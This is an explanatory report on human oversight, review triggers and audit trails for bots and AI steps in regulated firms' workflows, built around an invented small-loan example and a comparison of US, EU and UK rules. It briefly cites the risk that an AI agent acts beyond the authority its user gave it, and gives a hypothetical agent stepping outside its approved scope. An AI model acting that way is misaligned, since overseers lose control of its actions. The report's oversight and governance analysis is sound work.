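# Human oversight, accountability and audit trails in robotic process automation and low-code AI workflows at regulated firms

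## How automated workflows run in a regulated firm

A regulated firm, such as a bank, insurer, broker or drug manufacturer, needs a licence or approval from a supervisor that can sanction it. Much of the work in these firms is clerical, such as copying customer details from one system to another, matching invoices to orders and sending standard letters. Over the past two decades, firms have moved part of this work to robotic process automation (RPA), software that carries out routine tasks by following a fixed script to operate other programs much as a clerk would. Each such piece of software is called a bot.

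The term robotic process automation (RPA) dates from the early 2000s. Cascais Brás, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital*, combined a literature review with practitioner interviews. They found that most definitions of RPA agree that a bot automates structured tasks, that it works on top of existing systems without altering them, and that the firm needs rules about its access, logs and controls. The definitions differ on how much intelligence a bot can have and still count as RPA, and on whether the IT department or the business should own the bots. Much of RPA's appeal comes from leaving existing systems unchanged. A bank with a thirty-year-old lending system, for example, can add a bot without changing the system's code.

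Firms now often combine bots with web forms, decision rules and AI models into workflows. One execution of a workflow, from trigger to end, is called a run.

### From trigger to exception

Every run begins with a trigger. UiPath, a large vendor of RPA software, supports four kinds. A time trigger starts the run on a schedule, a queue trigger when work is waiting, an event trigger when something happens in a connected system, and an API trigger when another program requests it. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which programs exchange data directly, with no screen in between.)

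Work usually waits in a queue. Each item holds the data for one case, such as an invoice or a customer record, and one process can fill the queue while another empties it. In UiPath's example, one process collects invoices and creates an item for each, and a second picks up the items and pays the invoices in a different application. Items with a deadline go first, ordered by priority and then by deadline. The rest follow by priority, with the oldest first among items of equal priority. A low-priority item with no deadline can therefore wait behind newer ones for a long time, which matters more for a loan application than for an invoice.

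The orchestrator is a program that sits between the queue and the bots. It schedules the bots and gives them the credentials they need to log in. UiPath's *Introduction* to its own orchestrator lists its main jobs as delivering the right version of each script to each machine, distributing the queue across the available bots, tracking identities and permissions, and storing the logs.

A person starts an attended bot on their own workstation, where they can watch it fill in a form and stop it if the form looks wrong. An unattended bot runs by itself. *Run unattended desktop flows* describes the sequence for Microsoft's Power Automate. The software signs in to a machine with the credentials in its connection settings, opens a remote session, runs the script, signs out and reports its activity. It keeps the screen locked throughout so that no one can see the script running. The run cannot go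 ahead on a Windows 10 or 11 machine if a person has left a session open, even a locked one.

Microsoft's training course *Run a Power Automate for desktop flow in unattended mode* gives two reasons for letting a bot run alone. The process may not need human oversight, or constant monitoring may be inconvenient or impractical. Only the first is a judgement about risk, and a supervisor is unlikely to accept the effort of monitoring as a reason for having no oversight at all.

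Once it has a session, the bot operates the target application through the screen or through an API. Screen-driven automation works on what a clerk would see. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to desktop flows*, a script can navigate an application by its interface elements (such as a button or text field), by images, or by coordinates, and it can handle old software such as terminal emulators as well as modern web pages. API-driven automation skips the screen and sends data to the API, which typically accepts the request or returns an error.

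Screen-driven bots can operate systems that have no API, but they break easily. The remote session of an unattended run may have a different screen resolution from the one used to write the script. The target element may then be missing, in which case the run fails visibly. Microsoft also warns that a script relying on keyboard or mouse actions may interact with the wrong element. This is more worrying, because a script that clicks the wrong button behind a locked screen can still finish and report success.

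A case that the script cannot complete is an exception. UiPath distinguishes two types, with an example in which a bot copies employees' phone numbers into a financial application:

- If the application freezes and the bot cannot find the field, that is an application exception. The cause is technical, so trying again may well work, and the orchestrator can retry the item automatically.
- If a phone number lacks a digit because someone mistyped it, that is a business exception. Trying again is pointless, and by default the orchestrator does not. The sensible course is to notify a person.

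UiPath lets a firm assign failed items to a reviewer, who assesses each one and changes its review status. The builder, who assembles the workflow, decides which of the two types each failure counts as. So the builder also decides, perhaps without thinking of it that way, which problems a person will hear about.

A retry may enter a record twice if the target system saved the record but froze before confirming it. The builder can prevent this by making the script look for an existing record first. UiPath can refuse a second queue item with the same reference number as an earlier one, but this check does not cover retried items.

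Exceptions also catch only what looks like a failure. A phone number with a missing digit fails, but a complete number that belongs to somebody else is accepted. A firm can attach a schema, a formal description of the fields each item must contain, so that UiPath fails any item that does not fit. However, this does not catch false data that is well-formed.

### Who builds the workflows

A low-code platform lets people build workflows from ready-made blocks with little or no programming. A block might show a form, check a condition, send an email, call an AI model or start a bot. The builder drags the blocks into order and fills in their settings. In Power Automate, a cloud flow (a workflow on Microsoft's servers) can start a desktop flow (a bot on a Windows machine), so one workflow can run from a customer's web form to data entry in an old in-house system.

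RPA tools already worked in much this way, and that is how business staff came to be builders. As Cascais Brás and colleagues describe it, developers assemble bots from existing components through a simple interface, so staff need only brief training before they can configure and deploy one. Microsoft lists "Business User" and "App Maker" as the audience of its course on unattended bots. The *Unattended RPA Admin Guide*, from Britain's National Health Service, takes staff through the setup click by click, up to the point where they enter the credentials they themselves use to log in to the machine. (Most security teams would rather see a machine account there, a login that only software uses.)

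The person who knows a process best can now automate it without waiting for an IT project, but an expert in lending, for example, may never have had to think about what happens when a script stops halfway. Cascais Brás and colleagues report that the literature advises against leaving IT out of the decisions, because IT looks after infrastructure and security. They also describe three ways that firms divide the work. In a centralised model, one expert team, often called a "centre of excellence", handles all the bots. In a federated model, the central team supports business units that run their own bots. In a decentralised model, the units have the most freedom. The usual advice is for firms new to RPA to start with a centralised or federated model, and for only firms with long experience to use a decentralised one. Nordea, a Nordic bank, uses a mixed model in which a central team handles most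 RPA matters and the operating units have some of the responsibilities.

### AI steps and AI agents

A fixed script does the same thing every time it gets the same input and the same screens, and anyone can read the script to see why. An AI step is a block that calls a model at one point in an otherwise fixed workflow. Some of these models are statistical. They learn from past cases to turn a set of figures into a score, and the same figures ordinarily produce the same score until someone retrains the model. Others are generative. They produce text, which may vary for the same input and can be wrong even when it is fluent.

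An AI agent goes further, using a language model to choose its own steps and tools to reach a goal. Greg Ruppert writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (2026) that agents can "plan, make decisions, and take actions to achieve goals" without predefined rules. Ruppert is the chief regulatory operations officer of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. He lists types of agents that brokers were beginning to explore, including agents for fraud detection, trade surveillance and trade execution. The most similar to RPA bots are "process automation and optimization" agents, which run and adapt business workflows across several systems with minimal human intervention. Among the risks he names, an agent may act beyond the authority its user meant to give it, and its many steps of reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards.

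For anyone who has to oversee the work, I think the most important difference is when the order of the steps gets settled.

The builder of a scripted workflow sets the order of its steps beforehand, so one careful review of the diagram covers every run. An agent chooses the order during the run, so similar cases can take different routes.

### A small-loan workflow

Suppose a bank offers small personal loans online. The bank is invented, though each part of its workflow is of an ordinary kind. An analyst in the lending department built the workflow on a low-code platform. The head of consumer lending is the process owner, the manager responsible for the business process that the workflow carries out. There are six steps:

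1. A low-code form takes the application, including the amount and a photograph of a recent payslip. Submitting the form triggers the run.
2. A generative AI step reads the applicant's monthly income from the payslip and gives a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should indicate how likely the reading is to be right.
3. A statistical model scores credit risk. From the income, existing debts and repayment history it estimates the chance that the applicant will not repay.
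4. A fixed rule approves the application if the risk is below one cut-off, declines it if the risk is above a second, and refers everything in between to a loan officer.
5. An unattended bot keys the result into the lending system, an old application with no API.
6. A language model drafts the letter that gives the applicant the result.

The referral in step 4 is a checkpoint, a point in a workflow where a person must or may review the work before the workflow continues or after it has acted. The loan officer who decides the referral is the reviewer. The law does not treat all six steps of the workflow alike.

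Suppose an applicant earns 2,400 a month, but step 2 reads the figure as 4,200 with a confidence of 0.95. Because 4,200 is a plausible income, no schema rejects it. The risk model calculates correctly from the wrong figure and returns a low risk. The rule approves the loan, the bot enters the approval accurately into the lending system, and the applicant receives an approval letter for a loan they may not be able to repay. No step raises an exception, so the run looks the same as a good one on the orchestrator's screen.

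The example contains three AI steps but no agent. The bank could instead give a language model the goal of processing the application, along with access to the payslip reader, the credit data and the lending system. This agent might request a second payslip from one applicant but not from the next. That could improve service and might well catch the misread income, but the diagram would no longer show what had happened in a particular case, and the bank would depend entirely on its record of the run.

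### How many firms use AI this way

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, 86% of the 196 responding firms reported using AI. The figure was 75% in the 2024 report of the same name and 58% in 2022.

Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey, with its detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by what the agents may do:

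| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers. These categories overlap, since one firm can have several kinds of agent. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that in most deployments the agent recommends and people keep responsibility for the decision and its execution.

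Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the rise from 75% to 86% is only a rough guide, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. It also notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, so large firms heavily influence some of the totals.

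The 2% is also a poor measure of how much people still decide. The small-loan bank would presumably answer that it uses AI but has no agents, so it would not be counted among the firms whose agents approve customer outcomes. Yet a fixed rule does the approving in its workflow, and no person decides anything except the referrals. Few firms could therefore report autonomous agents even if a great many decisions are made without anyone looking at them.

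Figures elsewhere also vary widely with the definitions used. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The British figure is 2%, so the two can hardly be using "autonomy" in the same sense. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026, and HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% already used agentic AI in their operations. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports a lower figure, 13% of financial institutions, from a study by the Hong Kong Academy of Finance's research arm with fieldwork between January and July. Firm size probably explains some of that gap.

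### Three questions about every step

Whatever the right count is, a firm that runs a workflow like the small-loan one must be able to answer three questions about each step.

The example has one human checkpoint, at the referral, and the misread payslip never reaches it. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that brokers consider where to have a "human in the loop" for agents, and the same question applies to a bot or a scoring model. A checkpoint does little good if the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen.

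In the example, responsibility for the outcome could fall on the analyst who built the workflow, the process owner, the loan officer, the vendor of the payslip reader or the bank itself. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's account of a global survey, reports unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over who is responsible, although the established regulatory standard puts accountability and liability on the financial firm.

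Regulators look for an audit trail, a time-ordered, protected record of who or what did what, from which someone can reconstruct a decision. For the applicant with the misread payslip, a reviewer would need to be able to find, perhaps years later, the photograph, the figure of 4,200, the confidence score, the version of the risk model and the cut-offs in force on the day.

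## Which rules apply to each step of a workflow

The small-loan workflow falls under several sets of rules. Some apply to a type of tool, such as a statistical model or an AI system, and others to a type of decision, such as granting credit. Because the workflow uses several types of tool, the bank has to classify each of the six steps separately, and the classifications differ by country.

### United States: the model guidance of April 2026

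The main American guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC published the same guidance with its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew several older texts, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

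The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. In a footnote, they also exclude generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

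Step 3 of the loan workflow, which estimates the chance that an applicant will not repay, is a model in this sense. Under SR 26-2, the bank would normally validate it before first use, compare its estimates with whether borrowers repaid, and keep monitoring its performance for signs of decline. The agencies also look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. How rigorously the bank does these things depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on its output.

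The other steps are mostly out of scope. The web form in step 1 and the bot in step 5 follow fixed instructions, and generative models do the work in steps 2 and 6. Step 4 is less clear. Its rule only compares a number with two cut-offs, but someone at the bank chose those cut-offs, probably from an analysis of expected losses. The exclusion for deterministic software does not cover rules based on statistical or financial theory. A cautious bank would review the cut-offs together with the model.

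SR 26-2 also affects step 2 indirectly. The agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, and the tests they describe include a critical assessment of inputs. A validator who applied this carefully would ask where the income figure in step 3 comes from and how often it is wrong. Those questions could have uncovered the payslip problem even though the payslip reader is out of scope.

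The agencies ask only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices guide its choice of controls for the tools they exclude. They do not explain what those controls might be or how to test a generative model. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, this leaves bankers to sort out the hard questions about AI agents themselves. The agencies seem aware of the difficulty, since they announced in April that they planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI.

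The exclusion leaves other rules in place. Generative systems that decide on loans are still subject to fair-lending law, the rules on notices to declined applicants and supervisors' expectations about vendors, according to a post on the blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial firms. In the blog's account, banks lost one common framework for defending such a system to an examiner.

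The guidance is fairly light even for step 3. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. They state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner presumably could not criticize the loan bank merely for departing from the guidance on validation, but could if weak validation had left it with many loans that borrowers cannot repay.

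### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business.

The title is misleading to anyone who knows the term from AI research, where superintelligence means a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order, reprinted in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their official documents, though not in statutes. An OCC document would therefore use the new term for the payslip reader in step 2. The technologies are the same as before,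 because the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, points to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

Under the OCC (2026) framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. Examiners may classify a use by its consequences, how much agency people have delegated and the degree of human oversight, and need not consider how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

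The framework has sixteen components under six pillars. Two of the components, human review and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
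| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance; human review and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit |

The OCC also gives an illustrative scale of four tiers. Tier 4 covers low-risk tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data, and Tier 1 covers critical uses that combine some autonomy with a high impact on consumers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's lending examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer messages in Tier 2. The factors in assigning a tier include whether the bank can reverse a decision,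 how sensitive the data are, and whether someone can trace an output to a reason that would suffice in the notice a lender must send a declined applicant. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor fixed controls for each tier.

The loan workflow as a whole looks like Tier 1 because it decides on credit in a single run, usually without a person. The letters in step 6 might be Tier 2 on their own. No agent sends them, but a language model drafts what the customer will read, and the OCC singles out invented statements about fees and rates as a compliance risk. Step 2 is harder to classify because the example went wrong there, even though a tool that reads one number from a photograph looks harmless.

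The OCC's supervisory framework for "super intelligence" does not bind banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is permissive, mostly covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may still refer to the framework. A national bank would therefore be unwise to ignore it. The framework does not apply to banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

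The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, because the April principles apply to other models. Together, the two documents therefore cover steps 2, 3 and 6. Neither plainly covers the fixed rule that approves loans or the bot that enters the approvals into the lending system.

This is odd because the bot closely resembles the OCC's example of a rules-based agent that can initiate transactions. It is unclear whether a scripted bot counts as an agent here. The legal definition of artificial intelligence behind the term goes on to describe systems that build models from what they perceive and draw inferences from those models, and a bot that replays a script does neither. Even if the bot is not covered, the bank must still manage it, since ordinary expectations about internal controls and operational risk apply to all of a bank's software. Some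 of the OCC's best advice would also suit the loan bot, which could keep running normally in the technical sense while taking harmful actions. According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC recognises that systems can fail this way and suggests limits on permissions and ways to suspend them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law, carries fines, and applies across all sectors. A bank has to ask whether a tool is an AI system and, if so, whether its use is high-risk.

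Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may also adapt after deployment. For workflows, inference is the most important part of this definition. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people for carrying out operations automatically. The web form and the bot therefore fall outside the definition, as does a cut-off rule that an analyst wrote, if it stands alone. In the loan workflow, the rule does not really stand alone because it does nothing without the score from step 3. If the bank puts the score and the rule into service as one system, the rule becomes part of an AI system.

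Even step 3 may not count as an AI system. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method far older than the current wave of AI. In non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission placed some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition of an AI system because they do not go beyond basic data processing. But the lawmakers expressly listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, which suggests they did not mean to exclude most traditional scorecards. A bank with a simple scorecard could argue that it falls outside the definition, but it probably should not base its compliance on that argument.

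Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those closest to the business of financial firms are creditworthiness assessment and, in life and health insurance, risk assessment and pricing. Both categories concern individuals. The credit category excludes systems that score companies or detect financial fraud, and the insurance category excludes the use of AI to price motor or home cover.

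A system in one of these areas can still avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The preamble's example of such a task is converting unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes reading an income from a photographed payslip. The vendor of the payslip reader might well claim the exemption, but it would then have to document its assessment and register the system, with a simpler form since the 2026 amendments. The claim looks weak in this example, because one misread figure was enough to get the loan approved. Step 3 cannot use the exemption because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk.

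The high-risk duties, including those on human oversight and logging, do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. In the Official Journal, the European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The timetable is now as follows.

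| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the loan workflow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duty to support staff's AI literacy | Training for staff who work with steps 2, 3 and 6 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Step 6, if its system is new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August | Step 6, if its system is older |
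| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Step 3, and perhaps steps 2 and 4 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | None |

The marking duty falls on the system's provider, which is not always the technology company. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an organisation that puts its own name on an AI tool can be the provider, even if the underlying model comes from someone else. The bank may therefore have to make sure its letter-drafting tool marks its text, and will probably depend on the model's vendor to make that possible.

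Legal 500 advises firms not to count on another delay, since the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. The high-risk duties apply from December 2027, but a credit model already in service by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders regularly retrain their models on newer data, so disputes seem likely over whether retraining counts as a significant design change. National financial supervisors will generally enforce the high-risk rules against banks. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some systems built on general-purpose models, but exclude systems that financial institutions provide and financial supervisors already oversee.

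### Medicines: the EU's draft Annex 22

Drug makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on production and quality control. The current version of Annex 11 to the EU's GMP guide dates from 2011 and covers computerised systems, including bots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, which was open for comment until 7 October 2025. This report describes that draft. Manufacturers can check EudraLex Volume 4, the Commission's collection of GMP rules, for any final version.

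The draft applies to critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and allows only static, deterministic models for them. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A manufacturer should not use generative AI, including language models, for anything critical, but may use it elsewhere if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

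For a permitted model, the manufacturer has to describe the intended use, test the model on data not used to train it, and set a pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If a model reports its confidence, the draft suggests that it should return "undecided" instead of a prediction when its confidence is below a threshold.

Suppose a factory used a workflow like the loan one to accept raw materials. A generative step reads a batch's purity from the supplier's certificate, a static model predicts whether the finished product will meet its specification, and a fixed rule releases the material. The static model could pass under the draft, but the generative step could not, because the release depends on its reading. The "undecided" threshold alone would have been of limited help in the loan example, where the misread income had a high confidence score.

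### United Kingdom: existing rules and SS1/23

In Britain, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, apply their existing rules to AI and have not written any specifically for it. The main text on models is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, so it does not apply to most small lenders.

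The PRA's definition of a model resembles the American one but is broader, since both inputs and outputs may be qualitative. The payslip reader and the letter drafter could therefore count as models in Britain even though they are out of scope in the United States. The PRA also expects a bank to consider applying the relevant parts of its model controls to deterministic rules that are complex and materially affect business decisions. The rule in step 4 is hardly complex, but it is certainly material, so a British bank would at least have to consider whether those controls should apply to it.

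### Consequence or technique

The same six steps come out differently under each of the financial regimes:

| Step | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | EU AI Act | PRA's SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web form | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 2. Payslip reader | Outside, except as a source of inputs | Covered | AI system, possibly high-risk | Arguably a model |
| 3. Risk model | Covered | Mostly left to SR 26-2 | High-risk from December 2027 | Model |
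| 4. Cut-off rule | Arguable | Unclear | Outside unless part of step 3's system | Bank should consider it |
| 5. Bot | Outside | Unclear | Outside | Probably outside |
| 6. Letter drafter | Outside | Covered | AI system with a marking duty | Arguably a model |

Most of these differences come from the technique used at each step. If the bank replaced the generative payslip reader with an older kind of machine-learning reader, SR 26-2 would arguably start to apply to step 2, because the agencies exclude only generative and agentic AI. The OCC's framework would matter less. But an applicant whose income the new reader misread would receive the same unaffordable loan. Rules that depend on technique also give firms some incentive to choose a technique for its regulatory treatment.

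One reason to base the rules on technique is that different tools fail in different ways. The European Union justifies separate rules for high-risk AI by pointing to risks inherent in the technology, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. A bank can test a scoring model by comparing its estimates with later repayments, but a bot makes no estimates and needs to be tested on a screen whose layout has changed. Technique is also easy to establish in advance. The builder knows whether a block calls a language model, whereas the losses from misread payslips may not be apparent until the loans go bad.

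Ranking systems by consequence can also hide important differences between them. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives credit ratings in the early 2000s as an example of classifying too broadly. The market and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were corporate debt or slices of a pool of much weaker mortgage securities. Labelling both a scoring model and an AI agent Tier 1 would have the same weakness, because an examiner would learn that both are important but not how either might fail.

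A test based on technique, however, exempts tools that can do a great deal of harm. An unattended bot that selects the wrong field can enter the wrong result for every applicant in the queue overnight. A fixed rule with a badly chosen cut-off can refuse loans to thousands of people who would have repaid them. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to either tool on its own, because neither infers anything. There seems little reason to give applicants less protection from simple tools than from sophisticated ones.

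A large bank may run hundreds of bots that can move money, so regulating by consequence could become unmanageable if every one got the heaviest treatment. The OCC's factors partly address this, because a bot with narrow permissions and a low payment limit, whose entries staff can easily reverse, would score lower than one with free access to the payment system.

A more serious difficulty is deciding whether to classify each step or the whole workflow. Judged on its own, the payslip reader has small consequences, while the bot in step 5 has large ones because it enters the approval. Yet in the example the reader caused the harm and the bot worked perfectly. A consequence test therefore works only if the bank applies it to the whole workflow and gives every step the resulting classification.

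The AI Act and the draft Annex 22 both consider technique and consequence, but in different orders. Under the AI Act, a firm considers technique first, so a harmful fixed rule is excluded before anyone considers the harm. Under the draft Annex 22, a manufacturer first decides whether the use is critical, then which techniques it may use. The second order seems better for workflows that combine scripts, models and generative AI, although the draft's ban on generative models in critical uses may become outdated, given how fast these models change. A bank could adopt the order without the ban. It would give all six steps the same classification as the credit decision they lead to, then choose tests to suit each step. It would check the payslip reader against payslips that a person has already read, and the bot against a lending screen that someone has rearranged.

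## Where human checkpoints are placed

The misread payslip never reached the small-loan workflow's only human checkpoint, the referral in step 4. The bank could have placed a reviewer elsewhere in the run or triggered a review on a different condition, and some of those choices would probably have stopped the loan.

### Positions in the run

Approval before an action is the strictest arrangement, because nothing happens until the reviewer agrees. In the loan workflow, the natural place for it is just before step 5, when the bot has not yet entered anything into the lending system. For this error, a checkpoint just after step 2 would work better, because the reviewer would compare one photograph with one number and probably notice that the payslip shows 2,400. Just before step 5, the reviewer sees a low risk score and a proposal to approve, and has to think of opening the payslip. Either way,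 the applicant waits until a reviewer is free.

Human review after an automated action avoids delaying it, but prevents harm only while the firm can still undo the action. A bank could send a loan decision within minutes, hold the money until the next morning, and have a reviewer check the day's approvals in between. Once the money has gone out, a reviewer who finds that the borrower's income was misread can offer easier terms but cannot prevent the loan.

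Review of exceptions alone costs little, since only the items that fail go to a person, but the misread payslip raised no exception.

A random sample misses most errors because it leaves out most cases. Banks use sampling mainly to estimate how often the workflow goes wrong in cases that nobody otherwise reviews. Loan defaults would reveal some of these errors, but much later, and would reveal nothing about applicants the bank wrongly declined.

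People also exercise oversight at design time, when they choose the cut-offs, the instructions to the language model and the fields on the form. The person who set the two cut-offs in step 4 has in effect decided more applications than any loan officer will. Design choices determine much less of what an agent will do than of what a fixed workflow will do.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and issues non-binding recommendations, included most of these positions in a draft released for consultation on 10 June 2026. The tenth of the twelve practices in the draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers human oversight and names six common forms of it.

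| The FSB's form | What people do | How the loan bank could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | A loan officer signs off each result before step 5 |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI monitor | A second model flags incomes that look odd for the applicant's job |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | An officer checks payslip readings with low confidence scores |
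| Human-in-command | Set the limits and the degree of autonomy | The head of consumer lending sets the cut-offs and the largest loan |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | The head of consumer lending stops the bot |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | A declined applicant asks a person to look again |

The FSB suggests having a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as those on health insurance claims. Letting customers contest decisions takes the bank little work because customers choose which cases to review, but it only catches errors that customers dislike. For example, an applicant who gets a loan because of a misread payslip has no reason to appeal.

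Britain has a scale based on the person's role. Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director of the FCA, reviewed AI in retail finance for the regulator's board. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five levels of autonomy:

1. The person is an operator and uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms.
2. The person is a collaborator who plans and acts together with the AI.
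3. The person is a consultant. The AI compares options and recommends, and the person guides it and decides.
4. The person is an approver. The AI prepares an action, such as a transfer, and the person authorises it.
5. The person is an observer. The AI acts continuously within agreed limits, and the person monitors the outcomes.

Mills does not expect every use to reach the fifth level, and thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous. He expects firms to sort tasks by risk, automating more of the routine steps that are easy to reverse and putting stronger controls on actions that are high-value or matter to the customer's outcome.

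The scale is for AI systems, but it fits the loan workflow if it is applied to each application separately. A referred application is at about the third level, since the model supplies a score and the loan officer decides. Every other application is at the fifth, although the workflow contains no agent. A bank that reported a single level for the whole workflow would hide this difference, and would probably choose the more flattering level.

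The FCA has not adopted the scale as a rule. Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' articles, notes that the FCA's board still has to decide which recommendations to take forward, and that the regulator planned to publish separately on good and poor practice in AI later in 2026.

### What sends a case to a reviewer

Unless a person approves everything, the workflow needs review triggers, conditions that send a case to a reviewer. Six are common.

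| Review trigger | Example at the loan bank | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value limit | Any loan above £5,000 | A mistake costs more |
| Low confidence score | A payslip reading below a set score | A mistake is more likely |
| Type of customer | An applicant who has told the bank of a serious illness | A mistake does more harm |
| Irreversible action | Paying out the money | Nobody can repair the mistake later |
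| New counterparty | Payment to an account the bank has never paid before | Fraud is more likely |
| Step outside the approved scope | An agent writes to the applicant's employer | Nobody has tested what happens next |

A value limit is the easiest of these to build and the easiest to get round. Anyone who knows that review begins at £5,000 can apply for £4,900, or split a larger loan into two applications. A new-counterparty trigger would send most first-time borrowers to review, so a lender relying on it would review nearly every application. The irreversible-action trigger has the same problem in lending because every approved loan ends in a payment.

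Of the six, only the confidence score had much chance of catching the misread payslip. The workflow records that score in step 2 but never uses it.

The FSB's June draft includes approval for agents' high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people first defined. For agents that carry out transactions, it also lists approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, a ban on direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail of the agent's actions.

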